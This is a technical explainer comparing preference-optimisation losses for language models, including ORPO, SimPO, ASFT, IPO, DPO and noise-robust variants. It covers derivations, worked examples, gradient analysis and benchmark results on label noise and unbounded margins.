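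p(y | x) = π(y | x)^(1/T)

The generation odds are p/(1 − p). With p_w for the winner and p_l for the loser, the loss on one pair is

−log p_w − λ log σ(log[p_w/(1 − p_w)] − log[p_l/(1 − p_l)])

The first term is the supervised loss on the winner, averaged over its tokens. The second term, weighted by λ, is the logistic loss whose margin is the log of the ratio of the winner's generation odds to the loser's. λ was between 0.1 and 0.25 for the three largest models in the paper.

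Suppose p_w is 0.8 and p_l is 0.6. The generation odds are 4 and 1.5, their ratio is 2.67, and the margin is 0.98. The predicted preference probability is 72.7%.

Hong and colleagues explain odds of k as meaning that the policy is k times more likely to generate the response than not. That would be true if the odds were computed from the whole response's probability, but p describes a typical token. The winner in the first section's example has generation odds of 4, yet its whole-response probability is 2 × 10⁻⁴¹. The values of p for different responses can also sum to more than 1, as 0.8 and 0.6 do.

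### Why the odds need length normalisation

Without length normalisation, using odds instead of probabilities would make almost no difference in ORPO, because a whole response's probability is usually so small that its log-odds and log-probability are nearly equal. For example, a response of 100 tokens with probability 0.5 each has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so both values are about −69.3. ORPO's margin would then be nearly the log of the ratio of the policy's probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses. Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) uses this margin, scaled by a factor β, and also has a supervised term.

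After normalisation, the same response has p = 0.5, a log-probability of −0.69 per token and log-odds of 0, so it matters whether the loss uses odds or probabilities.

Normalisation also shrinks the margins of long responses. The example pair from the first section had log-probabilities of −93.7 and −95.3, which give pair odds of about 5. If both responses have 420 tokens, the length-normalised probabilities are 0.800 and 0.797, and ORPO predicts a preference of only 50.5%. To predict 75%, it would need probabilities such as 0.874 and 0.698, which over 420 tokens put the two log-probabilities about 94 apart. For the same 75% preference, DPO with β = 0.1 requires the log-odds to change by 11. ORPO's ideal policy is therefore much more extreme than DPO's on long responses, although training normally stops long before reaching it.

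### The preference probability behind the odds ratio

Applying σ to a difference of log-odds gives the winner's odds divided by the sum of both odds. Multiplying the top and bottom of that fraction by (1 − p_w)(1 − p_l) gives

σ(log-odds of p_w − log-odds of p_l) = p_w(1 − p_l) / [p_w(1 − p_l) + p_l(1 − p_w)]

If two archers each shoot once, independently, and hit with probabilities p_w and p_l, the numerator is the probability that only the first hits, and the denominator is the probability that exactly one hits. The fraction is therefore the probability that the first archer hit, given that exactly one did. With p_w = 0.8 and p_l = 0.6, it is 0.32/(0.32 + 0.12), or 72.7% again.

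This makes ORPO's preference term a Bradley–Terry model with the log generation odds as the score. The algebra is no reason to expect a judge's preferences to follow that score. DPO's score comes from solving the RLHF objective for the reward, but the odds score isn't derived from any such problem. The archer example is only an analogy, because a policy never runs two independent trials of this kind when it writes a response.

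### The gradient, and a slip in its explanation

The log-odds are log p − log(1 − p). Their derivative with respect to log p is 1 + p/(1 − p), which equals 1/(1 − p). Calling the margin m, the gradient of the preference term (before multiplying by λ) is

−σ(−m) [∇log p_w/(1 − p_w) − ∇log p_l/(1 − p_l)]

Hong and colleagues print this without the leading minus sign. The denominators amplify the gradient when the probability is high, since the factor 1/(1 − p) is 1.1 at p = 0.1, 2 at 0.5 and 10 at 0.9. They mistakenly write that this happens when the probability is low, but correctly write in the next sentence that learning accelerates as the winner's likelihood increases.

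For a response of one token with probability p, the derivative of log p with respect to the token's raw score, before the network converts scores to probabilities, is 1 − p. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore slows down as p approaches 1. Multiplying by the factor 1/(1 − p) cancels this slowdown exactly.

The weights on the winner's and loser's log-probabilities both include the factor σ(−m), which also depends on both probabilities. Their ratio is (1 − p_l) to (1 − p_w). With p_w = 0.8 and p_l = 0.6, the winner's weight is 1.36 and the loser's is 0.68. If the probabilities are swapped, so that the policy ranks the pair wrongly, the weights are 1.82 and 3.64. DPO always gives the two equal weight, whereas ORPO puts more weight on raising the winner when the policy ranks the pair correctly, and more on lowering the loser when it doesn't.

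The supervised term adds 1 to the winner's weight. At λ = 0.1, the correctly ranked pair has total weights of 1.14 on the winner and 0.07 on the loser, so the penalty on the loser is very mild. Experiments on Mistral 7B fit this. At λ = 0.1, the losers' log-probabilities did not fall. At 0.5, they fell while the winners' rose, and at 1.0 both fell while the gap between them widened. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the model trained with λ = 1.0 did worse than the one trained with 0.1 at maths, reasoning and extracting information, but better at roleplay and the humanities.

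### Are odds better than a ratio of probabilities?

A simpler margin would be β(log p_w − log p_l), a scaled log probability ratio. Hong and colleagues argue that this would suppress the loser too much. They drew pairs of probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 and found that the log-odds ratio spreads more widely than the log probability ratio. An odds-based margin can therefore reach a given size with less separation between the two responses' probabilities.

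The spread depends on β, though, and they tried only 0.2 and 1. For uniform draws, the standard deviation is 2.57 for the log-odds ratio and 1.41β for the scaled log-probability ratio, so the latter has the wider spread when β is above about 1.8. If p_w is 0.8 and the target margin is 3, p_l has to fall to 0.17 with the odds ratio. With the probability ratio, it has to fall to 0.04 at β = 1, but only to 0.18 at β = 2.

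Log-odds do have an advantage over log-probabilities when the winner is nearly certain. A log-probability cannot exceed 0, so at that point the probability ratio can grow only if the loser becomes less probable. Log-odds have no upper limit, so making the winner more probable can still increase the odds ratio. When both probabilities are small, odds and probabilities are nearly equal and this advantage disappears.

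The paper also compares two training runs with identical settings. With the probability ratio, the losers' average log-probability quickly fell below −4. With the odds ratio, it fell that low only after the model had begun to overfit. Because the runs shared their settings, the comparison does not show how a better choice of β would have changed the result.

### SimPO: average log-probability and a fixed margin

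Meng, Xia and Chen chose the probability ratio in *SimPO* (2024), with a larger β and one addition. Their loss is

−log σ(β log p_w − β log p_l − γ)

The constant γ is a target margin, so the loss keeps a substantial gradient until the winner's score leads by more than γ. The recommended ranges are 2 to 2.5 for β and 0.5 to 1.5 for γ.

Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) show in *RainbowPO* that when the policy already favours the winner, ORPO's preference term is approximately the SimPO loss with γ = 0 and β = 1/(1 − p_l), where p_l is the loser's length-normalised probability. If p_l is between 0.5 and 0.6, β is between 2 and 2.5, the range recommended for SimPO.

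A fixed margin, like HyPO's change to DPO, means that the probabilities of the judge's two possible choices don't add up to 100%. With p_w = 0.8, p_l = 0.6, β = 2.5 and γ = 1, SimPO gives the recorded choice 43% and would have given the opposite choice 15%. The margin also exaggerates preferences. For a judge who prefers one response 75% of the time, the best score difference rises from 1.10 with no margin to 1.78 with γ = 1.

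SimPO can be partly derived from reinforcement learning. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. The algebra used for DPO then gives a score of α log π(y | x) + α log Z(x), where α is the strength of the bonus. The second term cancels within a pair, which leaves the log-probability as the score with no reference policy. They present length normalisation and γ as practical additions rather than results of the derivation. Length normalisation disturbs the derivation because dividing α by each response's length leaves α log Z(x) × (1/T_w − 1/T_l) in the margin. This term vanishes only if the two lengths are equal or Z(x) is 1.

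Length normalisation matters more than γ in practice. On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 prompts against its own, and the length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Meng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B from its base version and reached 21.5% on this measure. The win rate fell to 16.8% with γ = 0. Removing length normalisation instead lowered it to 11.9% and led to long, repetitive text.

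Dropping the reference policy also saves memory and running time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the memory saving as 70 to 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters. Meng and colleagues found that training an 8-billion-parameter model without a reference policy took about 20% less time and 10% less memory than standard DPO. They add that DPO could match the memory use by computing the reference log-probabilities separately.

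Training without a reference model risks letting the policy drift. Çağatan and Akgün used the entropy bonus in online reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries. Pythia 2.8B never improved on its fine-tuned starting point, even at low learning rates, while training with a KL penalty remained stable. They suggest that SimPO avoids this problem because its fixed dataset and target margin partly substitute for a reference policy. They ran each setting only once.

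*ξ-DPO* (2026) objects that SimPO's margin is absolute. Scores of −1 and −3 differ by 2, and scores of −10 and −30 differ by 20, although the relative gap is the same. It therefore divides the difference by the scale of the scores. This changes what the margin means. A difference of log-probabilities is already the log of a ratio of probabilities, so a gap of 20 corresponds to a far larger ratio than a gap of 2.

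### ORPO's results in 2024

Hong and colleagues reported higher win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with ORPO than with DPO. Without correction for length, Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) won 6.35% of comparisons after ORPO and 0.78% after fine-tuning and DPO. Llama 2 7B won 9.44% with ORPO, compared with 7.70% for Meta's 13-billion-parameter chat model. Mistral 7B won 12.20% with ORPO, compared with 10.99% for Zephyr-β, a DPO model built on the same base.

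The DPO baselines look weak. The DPO run on Llama 2 produced text the researchers could not evaluate. The researchers trained with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for up to three epochs, although DPO usually needs much lower rates. With the smaller OPT models, ORPO's advantage was less clear. On HH-RLHF, a reward model scored ORPO's responses higher than DPO's 42% of the time at 125 million parameters, 49% at 350 million and 71% at 1.3 billion.

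Meng and colleagues tuned every method and started each from the same fine-tuned model, which also helped ORPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Before | ORPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, from base | 8.4% | 14.7% | 15.1% | 21.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.1% | 24.5% | 26.8% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, from base | 6.2% | 12.2% | 18.2% | 22.0% |
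| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 26.0% | 28.5% | 40.3% | 44.7% |

Zhao and colleagues found that one epoch of ORPO did not improve Llama 3 8B Instruct, which scored 22.9% before and after. They also found that adding a supervised term to a length-normalised version of DPO lowered its win rate from 44.3% to 39.9%, so ORPO's own supervised term is a likely cause.

### ASFT and the redundant supervised term

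Another odds-based loss helps to explain why the supervised term might do harm. Wang, Sun and colleagues proposed aligned supervised fine-tuning in *ASFT* (2024). Its preference term handles the two responses separately:

−log σ(log-odds of p_w) − log σ(−log-odds of p_l) = −log p_w − log(1 − p_l)

The two sides are equal because σ turns log-odds back into the probability. This is the ordinary loss for classifying winners as 1 and losers as 0, with p as the predicted probability.

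Wang, Sun and colleagues argue that Bradley–Terry losses reduce the loser's probability faster than they raise the winner's. Their evidence is the derivative with respect to each probability, which is larger for whichever response is less probable. But the same change in log-probability is a smaller change in probability when the probability is low. With respect to log-probabilities, DPO's derivatives for the two responses are equal in size. ASFT's have size 1 for the winner and p_l/(1 − p_l) for the loser, which is 4 at p_l = 0.8 and 0.25 at p_l = 0.2.

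Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, relate the two preference terms by an identity:

ORPO's term = ASFT's term + log[p_w(1 − p_l) + p_l(1 − p_w)]

In the archery example, ASFT maximises the probability that only the first archer hits, while ORPO maximises the same probability given that exactly one does. The bracket is the probability of exactly one hit. It cannot exceed 1, so its logarithm is never positive and ASFT's term is an upper bound on ORPO's. (The published proof also assumes that p_w + p_l is at most 1, which length-normalised probabilities often violate, but the bound holds without that assumption.)

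Minimising ASFT's loss need not minimise ORPO's when judges are inconsistent, although Gorbatovski and colleagues infer that it does so automatically. If a judge prefers one response 75% of the time, ASFT's term is smallest when p is 0.75 for that response and 0.25 for the other. Their log-odds then differ by 2.20, twice the judge's log-odds. ORPO's average term is 0.655 at these values, above its minimum of 0.562.

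The identity shows that −log p_w already appears inside both preference terms, and ORPO and ASFT add it again as a supervised loss. To test whether the repetition hurts performance, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback with and without the extra term. The figures are again length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|
| One stage from the base model, with the supervised term | 14.8% | 14.5% |
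| After separate fine-tuning, with the supervised term | 13.4% | 11.4% |
| After separate fine-tuning, without the supervised term | 24.1% | 16.4% |

DPO reached 23.4% from the same fine-tuned model. ORPO thus matched DPO on this test once fine-tuning was a separate stage, although single-stage training had been ORPO's main selling point.

The researchers also multiplied the log-odds by a strength parameter β, as DPO does with its own score. (This β is not ORPO's λ, which some software calls "beta".) Tuning β raised the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate by 3.5 points with ORPO and 8.3 with ASFT. On Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were 7.0 points with ORPO and 43.4 with ASFT, so much of ASFT's earlier weakness came from lacking β.

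### Pairwise and pointwise losses

With every method in the same form, Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight of them. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, meaning that the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. They class the other four, ASFT, APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO, as pointwise, meaning that the loss pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down separately. The last three use DPO's score. The researchers searched over β and the learning rate separately for each method.

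| Method | Type | Summaries, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 8B | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B | Maths, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2% | 11.4% | 26.8% | 19.0% | 32.8% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4% | 11.2% | 28.2% | 19.1% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6% | 10.6% | 27.7% | 21.5% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2% | 10.7% | 28.3% | 20.9% | 32.8% |
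| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6% | 10.4% | 23.2% | 17.3% | 30.8% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8% | 10.3% | 23.2% | 15.1% | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4% | 10.6% | 23.2% | 15.2% | 31.0% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2% | 10.6% | 20.8% | 13.5% | 30.8% |

The maths column is the average success rate on six sets of problems with checkable answers, and the others are win rates judged by a GPT-4 model. On the smaller Llama model, the two types are hard to tell apart. On the larger one, every pairwise method beats every pointwise method. The same held for Mistral 7B on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical prompts. If the labels "pairwise" and "pointwise" had nothing to do with performance, the chance of the four pairwise methods taking the top four places, as they did on the 8-billion-parameter model, would be 1 in 70, because there are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two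 groups of four.

The pairwise methods gave similar results after tuning, whether they scored responses by log-ratio to a reference policy (DPO), average log-probability (SimPO) or log-odds (ORPO). But ORPO was more sensitive to its settings. The standard deviation across its three best configurations was 2.3 points on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 0.7 for DPO.

Cal-DPO doesn't fit cleanly into either group, since its loss combines the pairwise DPO term with two pointwise terms. For a cleaner test, Gorbatovski and colleagues kept the score fixed and changed only the type of loss, using two further scores on the maths problems. With the AlphaPO score, the 14-billion-parameter model solved 31.6% with the pairwise loss and 29.2% with the pointwise loss. With a score based on the forward KL divergence, the figures were 28.4% and 27.5%. At 7 billion parameters, both gaps were only about 0.3 points.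 Even with the pairwise loss, the forward-KL score did worse than all four pointwise methods in the table. A poor score can therefore reduce accuracy more than the wrong type of loss, and the finding that the type matters more holds only among scores that already work well.

A reference policy still helped when fine-tuning data were scarce. With 1% to 5% of the usual fine-tuning examples, DPO and IPO did better than the other methods. With about 10%, all the methods came within 5% of their full-data results.

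### Prompt bias as an explanation

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to prompt bias, the average score that a model gives to the responses in the data for one prompt. Adding a constant to both scores changes a pointwise loss but not a pairwise loss, where it cancels. For ASFT with β = 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to this constant is p_w + p_l − 1. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 this is 0.4, so lowering both scores can reduce the loss even though the ranking is already right. The researchers suggest that a model trained this way uses some of its capacity to adjust the average, which leaves less for the pairs it still ranks wrongly.

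They tested this with tiny networks on 2,000 artificial prompts, each with two responses of known quality. In one version, they added 0.9 to both scores on about half of the prompts. Without this bias, all the losses produced equally accurate rankings. With it, pointwise losses removed more of the bias, and pairwise losses ranked more accurately in networks with three hidden units. The methods' results overlapped in networks with one hidden unit and converged with more than four.

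The researchers match these sizes to the real experiments. They argue that general instructions were too hard for the 3-billion-parameter model under either type of loss, summaries were easy under both, and only tasks of intermediate difficulty showed a difference between the losses. But they had no measure of difficulty apart from the results, so this explanation could fit almost any pattern of gaps. Measurements on the trained language models partly support it. Pairwise training left more prompt bias than pointwise training in the 8-billion-parameter model, where the gap in quality was large, but the results for the smaller model were mixed.

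## Labels that are certain or wrong

Annotators usually judge a preference pair only once. The response they pick then has an observed win rate of 100%, whatever the true preference probability, and the log-odds of 100% are infinite. The logistic loss is smallest where the margin equals the observed log-odds, so a larger margin always lowers the loss on such a pair.

### Unbounded margins

The DPO margin on a preference pair is βh, where h is the log of the policy's odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, divided by the reference policy's odds. The loss on the pair is log(1 + exp(−βh)), which falls as h rises for any positive β. If the policy can be any distribution and the two responses appear in no other pair, training keeps raising h, and the rejected response's probability falls towards zero relative to the preferred one's. β only changes how large h must be to reach a given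 loss. A loss of 0.007 requires h = 5 at β = 1 and h = 50 at β = 0.1, and training continues to raise h beyond these values.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, concluded that the KL penalty loses its effect as preferences approach certainty. This can happen even when the judge is uncertain. Someone who prefers one response 80% of the time has a 51% chance of picking it in three comparisons out of three, which makes the observed rate 100%.

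When responses appear in several pairs, the best-fitting scores can be finite only if no group of responses wins every comparison with the rest. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained a policy over three responses with one judgment per pair: A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. A never lost, so DPO moved all the probability to A at every value of β they tried. If C had beaten A instead, each response would have had one win and one loss, and the best DPO policy would have been the reference policy.

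They also report that DPO drives the probability of C, a response that never wins, to zero. The dataset printed for that experiment contains only A beating B and B beating A. No loss based on the pair odds would move C's score with those data, so the actual run presumably included a pair in which another response beat C.

In practice, margins stay finite partly because developers stop training early, while the gradient on each pair shrinks as its margin grows. If gradient descent could adjust a single pair's h directly in small steps, the time needed to reach a margin m would be proportional to e^m + m − 1, so reaching 10 would take about 145 times as long as reaching 5. The final policy therefore depends on the length of training and the learning rate as well as on β.

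The other is that all pairs share the network's parameters. Suppose 1,000 prompts have one pair each, and the judge picked the more polite response in 750 of them. If politeness is the only difference the network can detect, it has to give all 1,000 pairs the same margin in favour of the polite response. The loss is lowest when that margin is log(750/250) = 1.10, the log-odds of the rate observed across all the pairs. But a large network can also memorise the 250 exceptions, and then every margin can grow again. Early stopping helps if the network learns the common pattern first.

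Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that two-stage RLHF is less affected because reward models underfit in practice and never reach the infinite scores needed to fit labels that are certain. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) likewise describes the learned reward model as a source of regularisation that DPO removes.

### Identity preference optimisation

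Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' own remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the unbounded score with a win rate. Let μ be the distribution that supplied the responses for comparison, and let p(y ≻ μ) be the probability that the judge prefers y to a random response from μ. IPO maximises

the average of p(y ≻ μ) over responses y drawn from π, minus τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where τ has the role that β has in DPO. The objective belongs to a family in which some increasing function Ψ transforms each preference probability before averaging. If Ψ is the log-odds and the judge follows a Bradley–Terry model, the best policy is that of RLHF and DPO. IPO uses the identity function, which leaves the probability unchanged.

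The algebra that gave DPO's optimum now gives

π*(y) proportional to π_ref(y) exp[p(y ≻ μ)/τ]

so that h = [p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ)]/τ for any two responses. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so h can never exceed 1/τ.

To avoid estimating the win rates, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derive a loss that needs only the recorded choices. For each pair it is

(h − 1/(2τ))²

They prove that replacing win rates with single choices changes the average loss only by a constant if both responses come independently from μ. Olmo 3's pairs do not satisfy this condition because the winner always came from the larger model.

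For an isolated pair in which the judge prefers y with probability p, the average loss is

p(h − 1/(2τ))² + (1 − p)(h + 1/(2τ))²

Setting the derivative to zero gives h = (p − ½)/τ. The table compares this target with DPO's, which is log[p/(1 − p)]/β.

| Observed preference | DPO target for h, β = 0.1 | IPO target for h, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2.01 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 10.99 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 21.97 | 4.0 |
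| 99% | 45.95 | 4.9 |
| 100% | Infinite | 5.0 |

At 75%, IPO multiplies the reference policy's pair odds by 12 instead of 59,049. In the experiment where A beat both other responses, IPO's optimum with a uniform reference policy would be 45% A, 32% B and 23% C at τ = 1, and 96% A, 3% B and 0.1% C at τ = 0.1. The penalty therefore still limits how far the policy moves from the reference when every label is certain.

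### What the finite target costs

For a Bradley–Terry judge, DPO's targets add up along a chain of comparisons, but IPO's do not. If the judge prefers A to B and B to C 75% of the time, and therefore A to C 90% of the time, IPO's targets at τ = 0.1 for each pair taken alone are 2.5, 2.5 and 4.0. No policy can meet all three, because h for A over C must equal the sum of the other two, which would be 5.0.

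The compromise depends on μ. If all three responses are equally common in the comparisons, the optimal h for A over B is 2.17. If C makes up 80% of the responses and A and B 10% each, the optimal h falls to 1.70, although the judge has not changed. DPO's target would be 10.99 in both cases. With IPO, applying σ to the margin no longer gives a preference probability.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues see the change of scale as an advantage because log-odds give heavy weight to changes near certainty, which they consider potentially undesirable. Whether it is undesirable depends on the task. A response that is dangerous 1% of the time is much better than one dangerous 10% of the time, but IPO's objective gives that difference little weight.

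A fixed target can also stop training too soon. Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference policy's log-odds favour the loser by more than 1/(2τ), a policy with zero IPO loss still ranks the pair wrongly. At τ = 0.1 the limit is 5, which pairs of long responses often exceed. Bareilles and colleagues point out that if h has already passed the target, another recorded win for y pulls h back down, reducing y's lead. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) adds that IPO, like DPO, controls only the ratio between the two probabilities, not how far each one moves.

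The original paper tested IPO only on small artificial problems. Results with language models are mixed. In *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026), IPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 is 3.8 to 7.8 points below DPO's for each of four models. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison, the two were within about 1.5 points of each other. *BPO* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average accuracy of 43.1% for IPO and 41.0% for DPO on five sets of maths problems, using a 7-billion-parameter model. IPO led on four of the five sets, though its lead on one of them, AIME 2024, is a single problem out of 30. Some researchers still choose IPO for its bounded preferences, as in one of the training methods in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025).

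### Label smoothing and the unbiased correction

IPO limits how far any label can move the policy, but it does not model the chance that a label is wrong. Let the flip rate ε be the probability that the record reverses the judge's choice. If a judge always prefers y, then y wins a share 1 − ε of the records, and the best margin with many records is

log[(1 − ε)/ε]

If a preference is certain but its label is flipped at rate ε, the log-odds of the observed label are log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.20 when ε is 10% and 0.41 when it is 40%. A weaker preference, with probability η, is observed at a rate of ε + (1 − 2ε)η, so a 75% preference looks like 70% when ε is 10%. Flips at a constant rate below one half shrink the log-odds without changing their sign. But when a pair has only one record, a flipped label pushes the margin in the wrong direction without limit.

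Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare two ways of using a known flip rate. With m as the margin in favour of the recorded winner, the exact loss for the noisy record is

−log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)]

The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so this loss is never larger than

−(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

The second expression is the label-smoothed loss, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023 as conservative DPO. It treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε. Its derivative with respect to m is σ(m) − (1 − ε), so training on a single label stops at the finite margin log[(1 − ε)/ε].

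Chowdhury and colleagues' own loss has a different purpose, which is to equal the clean DPO loss on average. Let L₊ be the DPO loss on the correct label and L₋ the loss on the reversed one. Take a times the loss on the recorded label plus b times the loss on its reverse. Averaged over flips, this is

[a(1 − ε) + bε] L₊ + [aε + b(1 − ε)] L₋

It equals L₊ if the first bracket is 1 and the second is 0. Solving the two equations gives a = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and b = −ε/(1 − 2ε). At ε = 10%, the loss is 1.125 times the loss on the recorded label minus 0.125 times the loss on its reverse.

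Smoothing adds a small loss on the reversed label and lowers DPO's weight on a pair, σ(−m), by ε. The correction subtracts a small loss on the reversed label and raises the weight by ε/(1 − 2ε). The table shows the best margins for a flip rate of 10%.

| Loss | Weight on the pair | Clear preference, one label | Clear preference, many labels | 75% preference, many labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | σ(−m) | Infinite | 2.20 | 0.85 |
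| Label smoothing | σ(−m) − 0.1 | 2.20 | 1.52 | 0.66 |
| Unbiased correction | σ(−m) + 0.125 | Infinite | Infinite | 1.10 |

With many labels per pair, only the correction and the exact loss recover the judge's true log-odds. Smoothing shrinks margins that the flips have already shrunk. With a single label, only smoothing gives a finite margin. The correction overfits more than DPO in that case, because its weight never falls below 0.125 and its loss has no lower limit. The exact loss gives very little weight to a record that the policy strongly contradicts. At m = −5 its weight is 0.05, compared with 0.99 for DPO.

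Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for a simplified class of policies, the correction needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels. The factor is 1.6 at a flip rate ε of 10% and 25 at 40%.

They tested the losses on positive film reviews with GPT-2-large, reversing 40% of the labels on 10,000 pairs with clear differences in sentiment. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 for the corrected loss, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for label smoothing. DPO trained on the original labels also reached 0.99. The formulas predict smoothing's poor result, since its best margin for a clear preference at this flip rate is only 0.08. But when they trained a reward model with each loss and then used PPO, smoothing beat the standard loss, 0.87 to 0.78, and the corrected loss again scored highest at 0.94.

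The corrected loss used the true flip rate in these tests. For Anthropic's dialogue data, whose flip rate is unknown, the researchers tried four values and found that 10% worked best for the corrected loss. With that setting, Llama 2 7B improved its win rate over the fine-tuned model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for smoothing. The researchers also used 10% for smoothing, without tuning it separately.

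### How much noise training tolerates

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy, though some of these may reflect judges with different values. The paper's theory explains why models can still learn from such data. It covers DPO, IPO and SLiC training runs short enough that the loss stays within a constant factor of its starting value.

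All pairs have equal weight at the start of DPO, so the first step follows the average of their gradients. Randomly flipping a fraction ε of the labels reverses the gradients of those pairs, which on average multiplies the step by 1 − 2ε without changing its direction. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so the number needed again grows with 1/(1 − 2ε)². Im and Li prove that the ranking error on new pairs stays near zero at flip rates approaching one half if there are enough pairs and the network's representations of the two kinds of example are well separated.

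They checked this with Llama 3.1 8B on statements expressing particular attitudes, increasing the share of flipped labels in steps of five percentage points. Accuracy held up to a higher flip rate on a topic whose positive and negative examples lay 18.3 units apart in the network's last layer than on one where they lay 5.1 units apart. A smaller model separated the positive and negative examples less on both topics and did worse on both. The theory treats each response as a single token, and the experiments measured only whether the model ranked pairs correctly, so they provide little evidence about the quality of longer text.

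A method could try to find flipped labels instead of relying on them to cancel. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, calculate how well this can work with one label per pair. Even if we knew the judge's true margin, and a flip were as likely as not, the best guess about whether a label is flipped would be wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(|margin|)). For a 75% preference that is 25%, because an unexpected label may be one of the judge's less common choices. Identifying every flip in a dataset of n pairs requires margins of about log n. For 100,000 pairs that is 11.5, a preference of 99.999%.

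Their method, RW-DPO, therefore concentrates on labels that the policy strongly contradicts. Each pair has a reliability w, and the predicted probability of its label is wσ(m) + (1 − w)σ(−m). A reliability of 1 gives ordinary DPO, ½ makes the label uninformative, and 0 reverses it. After an initial DPO run, the algorithm lowers w where the policy and the label clearly disagree, retrains, and repeats. A penalty keeps w at exactly 1 where the policy and the label agree.

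RW-DPO's win rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%, and it exceeded that of DPO trained without added flips. Undoing the added flips could at best restore the original dataset, so part of the gain must come from something else. The method may also have corrected errors in the original labels or reduced overfitting to unusual choices.

For each batch, Cho and colleagues' method, GAPO, shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the average margin, and gives less weight to pairs whose margins fall furthest. With 20% of the UltraFeedback labels flipped, Mistral 7B had a length-controlled win rate of 27.8% with GAPO, 27.4% with Dr. DPO, which guards against worst-case noise, and 25.1% with SimPO. Without added flips, GAPO scored 35.7% and SimPO 32.1%. The flips lowered GAPO's win rate by 7.9 points and SimPO's by 7.0, which suggests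 that GAPO is the better method overall but not that it is less sensitive to noise.

They also flipped labels to favour shorter responses. When they flipped 20% or more, Dr. DPO ranked test pairs less accurately than ordinary DPO. These errors do not cancel out, and a correction that uses one flip rate for all pairs cannot remove them, because a consistent error looks the same in the data as a real preference for brevity.

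### Offsets for preference strength

Some datasets record how much better the winner is, which a binary label discards. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, put this information into the DPO loss:

−log σ(margin − Δ), where Δ = α log[score(y_w) − score(y_l)]

The scores come from people or from a classifier, and α sets the strength of the offset. With α = 1, a gap of one point on a seven-point scale gives Δ = 0, which yields the ordinary DPO loss, and a gap of six points gives Δ = 1.79. A gap smaller than one point makes Δ negative, which weakens the push to separate two responses with nearly equal scores. SimPO, by contrast, subtracts the same constant from every margin.

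Amini and colleagues justify the formula with the same Gumbel noise that leads to the Bradley–Terry model. If each response's perceived quality is its implicit reward plus this noise, σ(margin − Δ) is the probability that the winner's perceived quality exceeds the loser's by more than Δ. With the offset, the loss still falls as the margin grows, so the best margin is still infinite. But the offset changes how soon the weight on each pair fades, which affects which pairs influence a training run of limited length.

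In tests on reducing toxic text, the researchers trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model at several values of β. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, training with the offset roughly halved toxicity while DPO barely reduced it, and the gap narrowed with 10,000 pairs. They also trained a 6-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, computing the offset from human quality scores. At five sampling temperatures, GPT-4 picked the offset model's summaries over DPO's 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time. With 100 posts per temperature, only the 62% is clearly above half.

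Another option is a loss whose target depends on the grade. Bareilles and colleagues describe a generalised Bradley–Terry model in which the judge reports how much better one response is as a number c. If the reports are normally distributed around the score difference, the loss is half the squared gap between that difference and c, up to a constant. A single report is therefore enough to set a finite target. IPO's loss has the same form but treats every recorded win as a report of the same size.

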